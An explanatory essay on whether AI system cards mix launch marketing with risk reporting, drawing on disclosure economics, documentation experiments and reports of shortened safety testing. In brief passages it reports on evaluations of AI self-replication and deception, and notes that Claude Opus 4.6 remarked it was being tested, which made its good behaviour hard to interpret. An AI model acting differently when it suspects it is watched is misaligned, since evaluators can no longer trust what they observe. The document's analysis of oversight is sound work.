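# System Cards as Launch Marketing: Capability Claims and Risk Reporting in AI Model Documentation

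## What system cards are and why they appear at launch

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a system can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, which safeguards it has and, often, why the developer judged it fit for release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish them for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Some developers call theirs a model card. The card is usually published at launch with an announcement and tables of test scores that promote the model.

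A system card published at launch has to serve both customers, who want to know what the model can do, and people worried about accidents or misuse, who want an account of its risks. Critics suspect that promotion leaves too little room for risk reporting. Others regard the cards as the most complete safety reports available to the public, and a few observers think the warnings also work as advertising.

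### The model card of 2018

The practice began with a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) asked developers to attach this record of one to two pages to every machine learning model they released. The group, most of them at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They complained that people discovered a model's errors only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, if there was any, did little to help buyers foresee these errors.

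The proposed card has nine sections. The first two cover basic details of the model (who made it, when, and which version) and its intended uses, along with uses the developer advises against. The next four, on factors, metrics, evaluation data and training data, explain how the developer tested the model and what data it used. The last three cover quantitative analyses, ethical considerations and caveats.

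The quantitative section of the card shows a model's failures. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break test results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. In their sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, the model was much more likely to be wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it gave anyone else that label. A second sample card covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The model's first version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better, which is a reason to publish a new card with each release.

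The proposal had a commercial side from the start. Mitchell and colleagues thought that developers might publish cards partly because cards would help potential users compare and choose between models. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as a complement. They assumed that a careful review would first find that a model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks, and that the card would then accompany the model, so the card did not have to make the case for release.

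### From describing a model to justifying a release

The term "system card" came into use at Meta, whose *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot card for the system that ranks posts in an Instagram user's feed. Meta reasoned that a card for a single model was not enough, because the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, with quite different effects on people. Meta wanted non-experts to be able to read the card, and it warned that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system. It later published 22 of these cards, which explained ranking to Facebook and Instagram users and had nothing to do with launches.

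When OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions, in April 2022, it also published a document on the system's "Risks and Limitations". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later linked to this document under the file name "system-card". Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) noted that readers could find it by scrolling to the bottom of the main DALL·E 2 webpage. The document included OpenAI's own examples of how the system stereotyped lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, a practice known as red teaming, and one of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users. OpenAI did so, and about 400 people had access when the Vox article was published.

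The GPT-4 launch of March 2023 set the pattern for language models. OpenAI (2023) placed the system card after the appendix of a longer technical report, so the card's page numbers start at 41. The *GPT-4 System Card* names the model card paper and Meta's post as inspirations. It goes beyond both by describing, under the heading "Deployment Preparation", the steps OpenAI had taken since August 2022 to make the launch safer, and by presenting the release as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Much of the evidence compares an early version of the model with the launched version, which is a natural way to argue that the safety work had succeeded.

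This card deals overwhelmingly with risk. OpenAI called its safeguards limited and brittle, and admitted that it had hand-picked its examples. It also treated launch publicity as a hazard, because it might push rivals to race. Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and keeping communications quieter than for GPT-3 would both reduce that pressure, but OpenAI did not wait. The card also includes a product comparison, reporting that human raters preferred the new model's answers to its predecessor's on 70.2% of prompts.

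Later cards made both the justification and the capability reporting more explicit. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* (2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, describes tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, lists the model's capabilities before its risks and safeguards when summarising its contents. According to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 post by The AI Research Center, Anthropic also describes its cards as starting with capabilities, followed by safety evaluations and then decisions about responsible deployment. The post adds that the term "system card" has no standard meaning, and that one organisation may use it for an application's architecture and another for a family of models together with the decision to release them.

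*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four developers and concludes that system cards now help justify deployment to the public. Developers rarely call the cards safety cases, the engineering term for a structured argument that something is safe enough to use, but readers read them that way. The cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models has 124 pages.

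### What a developer publishes at launch

The system card is one part of a launch package. Claims about who reads which part are largely inferences, and the audiences overlap.

The announcement is the most prominent launch document, and its natural readers are customers and journalists. It makes the broad claim for the product. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement, for example, said that the model was less capable than people in many real-world situations but showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

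Tables of benchmark scores support the announcement, typically with rival models in adjoining columns. They are useful to software developers and companies choosing a supplier, and to researchers who follow the state of the art. The comparisons need care. Samadi observes that, according to Google's methodology supplement for Gemini 3 Pro, some of the scores for other companies' models came from those companies rather than from tests Google ran.

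The system card has the widest readership of all. Samadi lists the public, regulators, developers, researchers, journalists and future users. CDT (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, adds companies' compliance and governance teams, who use documentation to decide whether a planned use meets company policy and the law. These readers need different information. A researcher needs the exact conditions of a test, while a purchasing manager may need one sentence on whether the product is safe to install. Journalists do read the risk material. The Vox article, for example, took its pictures of lawyers and flight attendants from OpenAI's document.

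Some packages also contain a separate risk report, most likely to be read by regulators and safety researchers. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model did not reach any of the company's critical levels of dangerous capability. A separate report defines those levels and explains the conclusion. This division can make each document clearer, in Samadi's view, but it has a weakness if the short card circulates without the report that contains the evidence.

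No general rule required these practices when they took shape. *AI System Disclosures*, published in 2024 by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, reports that developers release cards voluntarily, often with longer technical reports on training and capabilities. A voluntary document has the most readers at launch, when the developer also has a release decision to defend.

### The tests behind the claims

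Most of the numbers in a launch package come from two kinds of test. A capability benchmark is a standard test of how well a model performs useful tasks, such as coding or mathematics. The GPT-4 announcement, for example, included results from professional and academic examinations. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Before the GPT-4 launch, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

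The result of a dangerous-capability test has consequences only if the developer has decided in advance what would count as too dangerous. Developers do this in a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond to them. The level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards is called a threshold. Anthropic, for example, had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

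Every such result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. In the card for o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, OpenAI cautioned that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting, further training, added software tools or longer runs might reveal more capability. Developers have a commercial incentive to put more effort into a coding benchmark, where it yields a better number for the announcement, than into a weapons evaluation, where it may push the model over a threshold that brings costly restrictions. Readers comparing the two kinds of results therefore need to know whether the developer tried equally hard on both.

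### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

The charge that system cards are marketing bundles together three claims.

One claim is that launch packages give capability more space, prominence or detail than risk. Anyone can test this by counting pages and checking what comes first, provided they say what they are counting. The GPT-4 card alone focuses heavily on risk, but the balance looks rather different across the whole GPT-4 package, where the announcement and technical report come before the card. Dangerous-capability results are also hard to classify as capability or risk, since a high score on a hacking test is a warning to a regulator and perhaps a selling point to a security firm.

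Another claim is that developers summarise their safety results too thinly for outsiders to check them. Evidence for this has to come from people who try to trace a conclusion back to the test behind it. Page counts don't help, because a long section can still omit the number of attempts or the model version tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

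The remaining claim, crowding out, is that developers would report risk better if the document did not also have to help sell the model. This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires knowing or estimating what the same developer would have published without that sales role. Staff accounts, experiments on disclosure, and comparisons with risk reports that have no sales function can help.

A system card can favor capability claims and say little about risk without the first causing the second. Suppose one card has 20 pages on capability and 20 on risk, and the next model's card has 120 and 60. The ratio has shifted from even to two to one, yet the developer has tripled its risk reporting. Risk reporting can also be thin for reasons unrelated to marketing. Meta worried about helping attackers. Mitchell and colleagues allowed that training data may be proprietary, and Brundage and colleagues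 accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. The science may also be immature, as OpenAI said of its own attempt to forecast whether GPT-4 would speed up a race. Marketing could even increase the amount of risk reporting, if a developer tests for risks and publishes the results because it has a launch to defend.

Marketing could also crowd out risk reporting in a card with no visible tilt toward capability claims. A card might divide its pages evenly and still suffer because the launch date left the safety team a week too little to repeat a doubtful test. Marketing is more likely to use up staff time before a fixed date, or the attention of a reader who has just finished the announcement, than space, since a PDF has no page limit.

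## What theory and experiments say about sellers' disclosures

Nobody can observe what a developer would publish if it had nothing to sell, but economists have long studied a similar problem, how sellers who know more about a product than buyers choose what to disclose. Some of their models predict full honesty and others predict selective disclosure, depending on conditions that one can look for in system cards, such as whether readers can check a claim and whether they know which tests the developer ran. A few experiments have also measured how people respond to AI documentation.

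### Why a seller might reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples by the box. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six", but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

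If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" to get a higher price. Buyers likewise conclude that a silent seller's box is empty, because anyone with even one apple would have mentioned it. Once buyers think this way, every seller with something in the box does best by stating the true number.

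Economists call this unravelling, and it is easier to see with several sellers. Three AI developers, for example, might have models that give dangerous answers to 1%, 5% and 20% of harmful requests. If all three keep quiet, customers assume each model has the average rate, just under 9%. The developer with the 1% model gains by publishing its figure. Customers then assume that the silent models average 12.5%, so the developer with the 5% model publishes too. Only the developer with the 20% model stays silent, so customers can infer its result.

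Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot falsify any. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives makes estimates that are right on average, and since they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The buyer's estimate therefore always matches the full data, which means the salesman has concealed nothing relevant to the purchase.

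Grossman was particularly interested in new products sold by a temporary monopolist, because customers know least about those. A newly released frontier model fits that description fairly well. He concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, the law need only forbid lying. A law that also forced sellers to disclose everything material could make things worse, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would publish so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers would have trouble finding what mattered. He advised extreme caution about applying his conclusion where disclosure is costly.

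The theory depends on demanding assumptions. If they all held for system cards, there would be little to worry about, because readers would treat every missing safety test as a failed one, and developers would publish their bad results to avoid having readers assume worse. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4's safeguards were limited and brittle is the kind of disclosure the theory predicts.

### Where the argument breaks down

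The seller's claims must be easy to verify. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A score on a public coding benchmark is closer to the diamond's weight, since a customer with access to the model can often repeat the test. A claim that the model adds little to the risk of biological attack is closer to the doctor's claim, because an outsider may not have the test questions, the version of the model without safeguards, or the expertise to judge the answers.

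Competition can therefore force developers to disclose capability results while putting much less pressure on them to disclose risk results. System cards would then cover capabilities more fully than risks, even if no one at the company wanted to hide anything.

Grossman's remedy for claims that are hard to verify is a warranty. A carmaker may not be able to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. That promise costs good carmakers less than bad ones. An AI developer could likewise promise to compensate people harmed by its model. This would not work well for the most severe risks, because the damage might exceed everything the company owns, and it might be impossible to prove which model an attacker had used.

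The theory also applies less well to severe risks, because unravelling depends on the buyer paying less when the seller stays silent. A company that buys a coding assistant loses little if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital, so it has little reason to pay less for a model whose card omits that risk. Regulators, insurers or the public would have to penalise the omission instead. The argument is stronger for flaws that affect the customer directly, such as invented facts or leaked data.

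When disclosure is costly, sellers whose quality falls below some threshold stay silent, according to the literature summary in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). The paper adds a model in which the seller privately knows the age of an otherwise exact observation. If certifying the age costs anything, sellers with stale observations stay silent. A developer that ran its safety tests on an early version of a model is in a loosely similar position, because repeating the tests on the final version takes time and admitting that the results are out of date makes them less persuasive.

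*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can also lead senders to systematically disclose unfavourable news. Bad news in a system card therefore does not prove that the developer has disclosed everything.

#### When readers do not know which tests were run

The most relevant exception for AI arises when readers do not know whether the seller has any evidence to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not future earnings. In his best-known explanation, a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news.

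In a simple example, 50 of 100 developers have tested their models for some danger, but readers do not know which 50. Half of the tests go well and half go badly. Readers score a model known to be safe at 100, one known to be unsafe at 0, and an untested one at 50, because it is equally likely to be either. The 25 developers with good results publish them. The other 75 stay silent, 50 with untested models and 25 with bad results, so readers give each of them the group's average score of about 33. A developer with a bad result would score 0 by publishing, so it stays silent. Readers are right to be suspicious of silence, but because some silent developers have no results to publish, that suspicion is not strong enough to make the others publish bad ones.

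The benefit of hiding a result shrinks as testing becomes more common. The average for the silent developers falls to 9 if 90 of the 100 developers have run the test, and to 0 if all 100 have. A safety framework that commits a developer to a particular test for every new model can therefore help even if it does not require publication, because readers will know that a result exists. The commitment has to be specific, because a promise to test for "cyber risk" leaves readers unsure how many tests the developer ran and which ones it dropped.

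Dye's setting is also simpler than a real launch. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that the sender in his model has only one signal, so disclosing it proves that nothing else is hidden. A developer may run dozens of evaluations, with several prompts and model versions for each. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes models closer to this case, including Shin's from 2003, in which the sender has many good and bad signals and can reveal any subset. Unravelling fails in these models if the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that there is no more. For example, a trader can hide a poor stretch by pretending that their record is shorter than it is.

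Milgrom recognised how much his result depended on verification. He assumed that the buyer could verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of verification. An outside auditor with access to a developer's full evaluation records could come close to verifying that statement, but an ordinary reader of a system card cannot.

An auditor could check only the tests a developer has run, and a developer that expects an unwelcome result might skip a test or run a weak version of it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) belongs to a line of research on senders who choose what to find out as well as what to reveal. Developers preparing system cards make this choice when they decide how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities, since a weak attempt can produce a reassuring result that they then report truthfully.

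#### When readers can take in only part of the evidence

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items. Suppose a developer has ten test results and a reader will remember three. The developer gives the three best, and a sensible reader assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. That assumption is correct, but the reader still cannot tell whether the other seven were slightly worse or much worse.

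This is a simple case of crowding out attention. Publishing all ten results in an appendix would help specialists, but a busy journalist or purchasing manager would still learn about only three. Grossman made a related point about buyers who do not know what to ask. A house can have more possible defects than a buyer can list, so it may be worth requiring sellers to disclose the ones they know about. Customers for a general-purpose AI model are probably in the same position, although safety researchers can ask some of the questions for them.

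### When promotion and risk reporting compete for the same hours

The disclosure models mostly explain what a seller does with evidence it already has. A developer also has to decide how much work to put into producing and explaining that evidence. The standard reference for this decision is Holmström and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* considers an employee whose employer can measure only some of their duties. If the employer pays more for the measurable duties, the employee works harder on those and may neglect the rest. For example, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, or to give the hard-to-measure work to someone else.

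In a model launch, sales, press coverage and benchmark rankings are easy to measure, but the value of a careful risk report is hard to measure because people may never find out that it helped prevent an accident.

A small example shows how the competition works. A launch team has 100 hours. It spends *b* hours on launch material and *r* hours on risk reporting, so *b* + *r* = 100. The developer wants to maximise

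2*m*√*b* + 2*s*√*r*

where *m* is the importance it attaches to launch material and *s* the importance it attaches to risk reporting. The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best division is the one at which another hour would be worth the same on either task. An extra hour is worth *m*/√*b* on launch material and *s*/√*r* on risk reporting, and setting these equal gives *r*/*b* = (*s*/*m*)².

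If the developer cares equally about both, it spends 50 hours on each. If a competitive market then doubles *m*, the ratio falls to one quarter and risk reporting gets only 20 hours, even though the developer cares about risk as much as before. If the team also grows to 300 hours, risk reporting gets 60.

| Situation | Hours available | Launch material | Risk reporting | Share for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
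| Both matter equally | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Launch material matters twice as much | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Same, with three times the hours | 300 | 240 | 60 | 20% |

From the first row to the last, the share of hours spent on risk reporting falls from a half to a fifth, while the number of those hours rises from 50 to 60. Identifying crowding out requires comparing the 60 hours with the 150 that the larger team would have spent if launch material had mattered no more than risk reporting.

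This result depends heavily on the number of hours being fixed. If the developer could instead hire as many suitable people as it liked at the same wage, it would add hours to each task until another hour was no longer worth the wage, and the hours it spent on risk reporting would not depend on *m*. If it began with 50 hours on each task, doubling *m* would raise launch material to 200 hours and leave risk reporting at 50. The share for risk would again fall to 20%, but launch material would not take any hours away from risk reporting.

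The model predicts crowding out mainly when a developer is short of something it cannot easily buy. In the last weeks before a launch, that could be the time of the few people who understand the evaluations, access to the final AI model, or the attention of the executive who must approve the documents. Over a year, a wealthy company can hire and train more people, so staff accounts of the final weeks are better evidence of crowding out than the size of a safety team.

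#### If safety reporting helps sales

The example assumes that only launch material sells the model, but a bank or hospital may insist on seeing safety results before it buys. If an hour of risk reporting has half the sales value of an hour of launch material, the importance of risk reporting rises by *m*/2, and the ratio *r*/*b* becomes (*s*/*m* + ½)². Risk reporting then gets about 69 of the 100 hours when *m* equals *s*, and 50 when *m* is twice *s*, compared with 20 in the original example. It never gets fewer than 20 hours, however large *m* becomes.

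Commercial pressure still reduces the time for risk reporting in this case, but it also keeps risk reporting from falling below some minimum. If the developer can also hire freely, it does more risk reporting than it would with nothing to sell, because safety reports help sales.

Customers are likely to reward reassuring safety reporting more than the discovery of serious problems. Developers could then use the time set aside for "risk reporting" to polish accounts of their safeguards, while leaving doubtful results unexplained. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this concern as "safetywashing", which means creating an appearance of safety with disclosures or metrics that do little to improve safety. The paper accepts that developers have reasons to disclose selectively, but argues that this would become harder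 if a model's card had to agree with its usage policy and licence. It also recommends outside audits and platform checks.

The worked example is only a way to reason about the charge. No one has measured *m* or *s* for an AI developer, hours are a poor measure of quality, and a company is not one person with a single aim. Holmström and Milgrom also wrote about an employer who can choose the pay scheme, whereas customers, investors, journalists and regulators all contribute to the rewards for a model launch.

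### Experiments with AI documentation

In a 2022 experiment on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested whether model cards help to sell models (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). They chose 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was almost 600 words. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in one week of November and 16 in the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

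Downloads can change for many reasons, so the researchers also followed 92 similar models that received no new card. They subtracted the change in downloads for these models from the change for the models that did receive one, a method called difference-in-differences. The result estimates the effect of the cards, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the new cards.

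In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). In the first and larger batch, the new cards had no detectable effect. Downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison group.

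Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch is not very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and a general drop in traffic should have affected the comparison group too. The batch that did show an effect had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could have made a large difference. The researchers drew the comparison models at random but do not say they assigned the new cards at random, and they called for larger randomised studies.

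If the 29% figure is even roughly right, 40 minutes of writing is very little work for that much promotion. But the experiment tested whole cards, so users may have liked the instructions, the description of the training data or just the sign that someone was maintaining the page. It provides no evidence that the limitations section, which most cards on the site lacked, attracted anyone. It is also unclear whether the result applies to a company choosing a paid frontier model that it already knows from the news.

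More recent experiments have looked at readers' choices. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. In use, good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%, but a third of the bad systems had a high accuracy score because they had done well in testing.

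Some participants saw no information about the systems, some saw only the accuracy score, and a smaller group saw both the score and the quality of the data behind each system, which exposed all the bad ones. Showing only the accuracy score is roughly like a launch package that reports a benchmark result but not whether it will hold up in practice.

How reliably that score identifies a good system depends on how many systems in the market are bad. If three of the ten are bad, eight have high scores and seven of those are good. If nine are bad, four have high scores and only one of those is good, so a high score is misleading three times out of four even though it is truthful.

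Participants used the accuracy scores sensibly, avoiding bad systems at high rates, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit shrank when most systems were bad. Even participants with full information were too cautious. They left only about 58% of decisions to systems they could see were good, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems, so this result does not show that the extra information made participants more cautious.

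For system cards, the experiment suggests that capability figures are useful even without the rest of the card, which critics of launch marketing sometimes overlook. But the experimenters chose what to disclose and ensured it was true, so no seller could pick the most flattering tests. A bad system also cost the participant money, whereas the harms that concern safety researchers often fall on other people.

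Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, tested software that produces reports with more information about risk than an ordinary model card. The reports list a model's risks by use, along with ways to reduce them. In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 50 developers to make the case for adopting a model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred the risk report to the model card for that purpose. This suggests that information about risk can help someone argue for a product, which supports the version of the worked example in which safety reporting has sales value.

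In a further study, Rao and colleagues had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry. With the risk reports, participants gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously. However, Rao and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, and their report was fuller and better organised than the cards. More cautious choices are also not necessarily correct. Still, the study is evidence that readers can use risk information when it is clear and connected to their task.

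Experiments can also study the people who write the cards. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card, including its ethics sections, while they work. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those who had the tool considered ethical questions more deliberately. The study is small, but its participants had no product to launch. If prompts improve what people write even without that motive, some of the gaps in model cards probably come from habit and inconvenience, and would remain if the cards had no marketing role.

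### Spin and inattention in other fields

None of these experiments varied how a developer described a given safety result or when the developer published it. Medicine and finance offer closer evidence on those points, though the analogies are imperfect.

In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues took 30 abstracts whose conclusions contained spin, all from trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten version. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence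 interval 0.07 to 1.35).

The effect is modest, and the interval almost reaches zero. Readers of the spun abstracts were also more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trials as less rigorous, so they did not simply believe what they read. *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017), a later, similar trial with primary care physicians in Japan, found no significant effect on how they judged the treatment.

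The comparison with system cards is closest for short summaries, such as a sentence in a launch announcement saying a model is safe to release. If the wording of an abstract can sway trained readers in their own field, such a sentence may sway purchasing managers and journalists. But clinicians reading an abstract can rely on a standard format and a conventional test of statistical significance. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have neither, which could make spin more effective or lead readers to discount the whole summary. The trial also measured opinions after one reading, while a company buying an AI model will usually try it first.

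DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied how investors respond to accurate information when they are distracted. They compared the stock market's reaction to earnings announced on Fridays, when investors may be thinking about the weekend, with its reaction on other weekdays. On Fridays, the immediate response was 15% weaker, the delayed response was 70% stronger, and trading volume around the announcements was 8% lower. Investors had the same access to the figures whatever the day, but they seemed to take longer to act on Friday announcements.

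Companies choose when to announce, which makes the weaker reaction to Friday announcements harder to interpret. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) argued that companies that announce on Fridays also get weaker reactions on other days, and attributed the difference to the type of company rather than to investors' inattention.

If the inattention is real, a risk finding could have less effect when it competes with the excitement of a launch or appears after that excitement has passed. In the stock market, investors who notice neglected earnings can profit by trading on them, which helps correct the error, but someone who finds a weak evaluation deep in a system card usually earns nothing for it. Delay may also matter much more for an AI model than for shares that are mispriced for a few weeks, since customers could already have built products on the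 model by the time anyone reads the risk section properly.

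## How the documents are drafted before a launch

The example of a launch team with 100 hours suggests that crowding out is most likely in the last weeks before a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of what happens in those weeks, but they say more about testing than about writing. Most of the complaints about time pressure come from anonymous staff and outside testers.

### Who runs the tests and who writes the card

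Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model of February 2026, describes the release decision step by step. Three teams (one for biology, one for cybersecurity and a new one called Takeoff Intel) test the model for dangerous capabilities and summarise their findings in a Capabilities Report. Another team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviews and criticises the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, receive both the report and the criticism and decide which set of safeguards the model needs. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the final results.

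That account ends with the decision on safeguards. In it, Anthropic does not explain who turned the Capabilities Report into the card's risk sections, who approved the wording, or whether marketing staff saw a draft. At this undocumented stage, a sales motive could easily influence which findings go into the summary and how they are phrased. Authorship is clearer for some of the outside tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, co-wrote the passage about its work.

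OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gives outside testers early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and includes summaries of their results in its system cards. The paper does not identify who writes the summaries. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish their own accounts. OpenAI says it reviews these accounts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. However, the contract excerpts it published require written approval without limiting the grounds for refusing it. Readers therefore have trouble knowing whether a tester found something that was left out of the card. In Dye's model, this uncertainty is what lets sellers hide bad news.

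Outside reviewers can still change a release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI, the review took several weeks and the reviewers' feedback changed the final experiments. OpenAI recorded in the system card which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. METR opened its own post on the review by warning readers that OpenAI had the right to approve the post.

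### When the launch date comes before the end of testing

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), cited eight people familiar with the process. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch, had less than a week. Criddle's sources attributed the shorter testing periods to competition.

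OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Both sides could be right. Automation saves time on dangers that testers already know how to look for, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions in hours. It helps less with a capability that testers discover by chance in the second month of testing.

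The sources correctly expected o3 as early as the following week. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* is dated 16 April (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeated the Financial Times story without adding new sources.

METR also tested o3. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, an excerpt from a TechCrunch article, quotes METR as saying that it tested the model "in a relatively short time" with simple tools and that more elicitation would probably have produced higher scores. TechCrunch later corrected the article. According to the version in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant that it had less time than it had for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning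 model. METR's statement therefore supports the claim that testing was short, but not that it was getting shorter.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. If that report is accurate, OpenAI had a launch date in mind before it had the results, though a bad enough result might still have moved the date.

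Developers do not readily accept that rivals set their timetable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to declare a "code red" and move staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 weeks later, in December 2025. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing, because the model had been in the works for many months (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but it does not show how long testers had with the model, since a model can take many months to build and still reach testers only in the last week before launch.

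Outside testers also had little time with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version for three working days. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another two days later. The model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo judged that better experiments would take significant time and declined to give a formal assessment. The first correction to the published card is dated 6 February, so the card came out less than two weeks after Apollo got access.

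In this case the test was too short to give readers a result, and Anthropic disclosed this in the card. It printed Apollo's statement that its work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. Neither Anthropic's account of the release decision nor OpenAI's post on external testing explains what the company does if a test is unfinished on the launch date.

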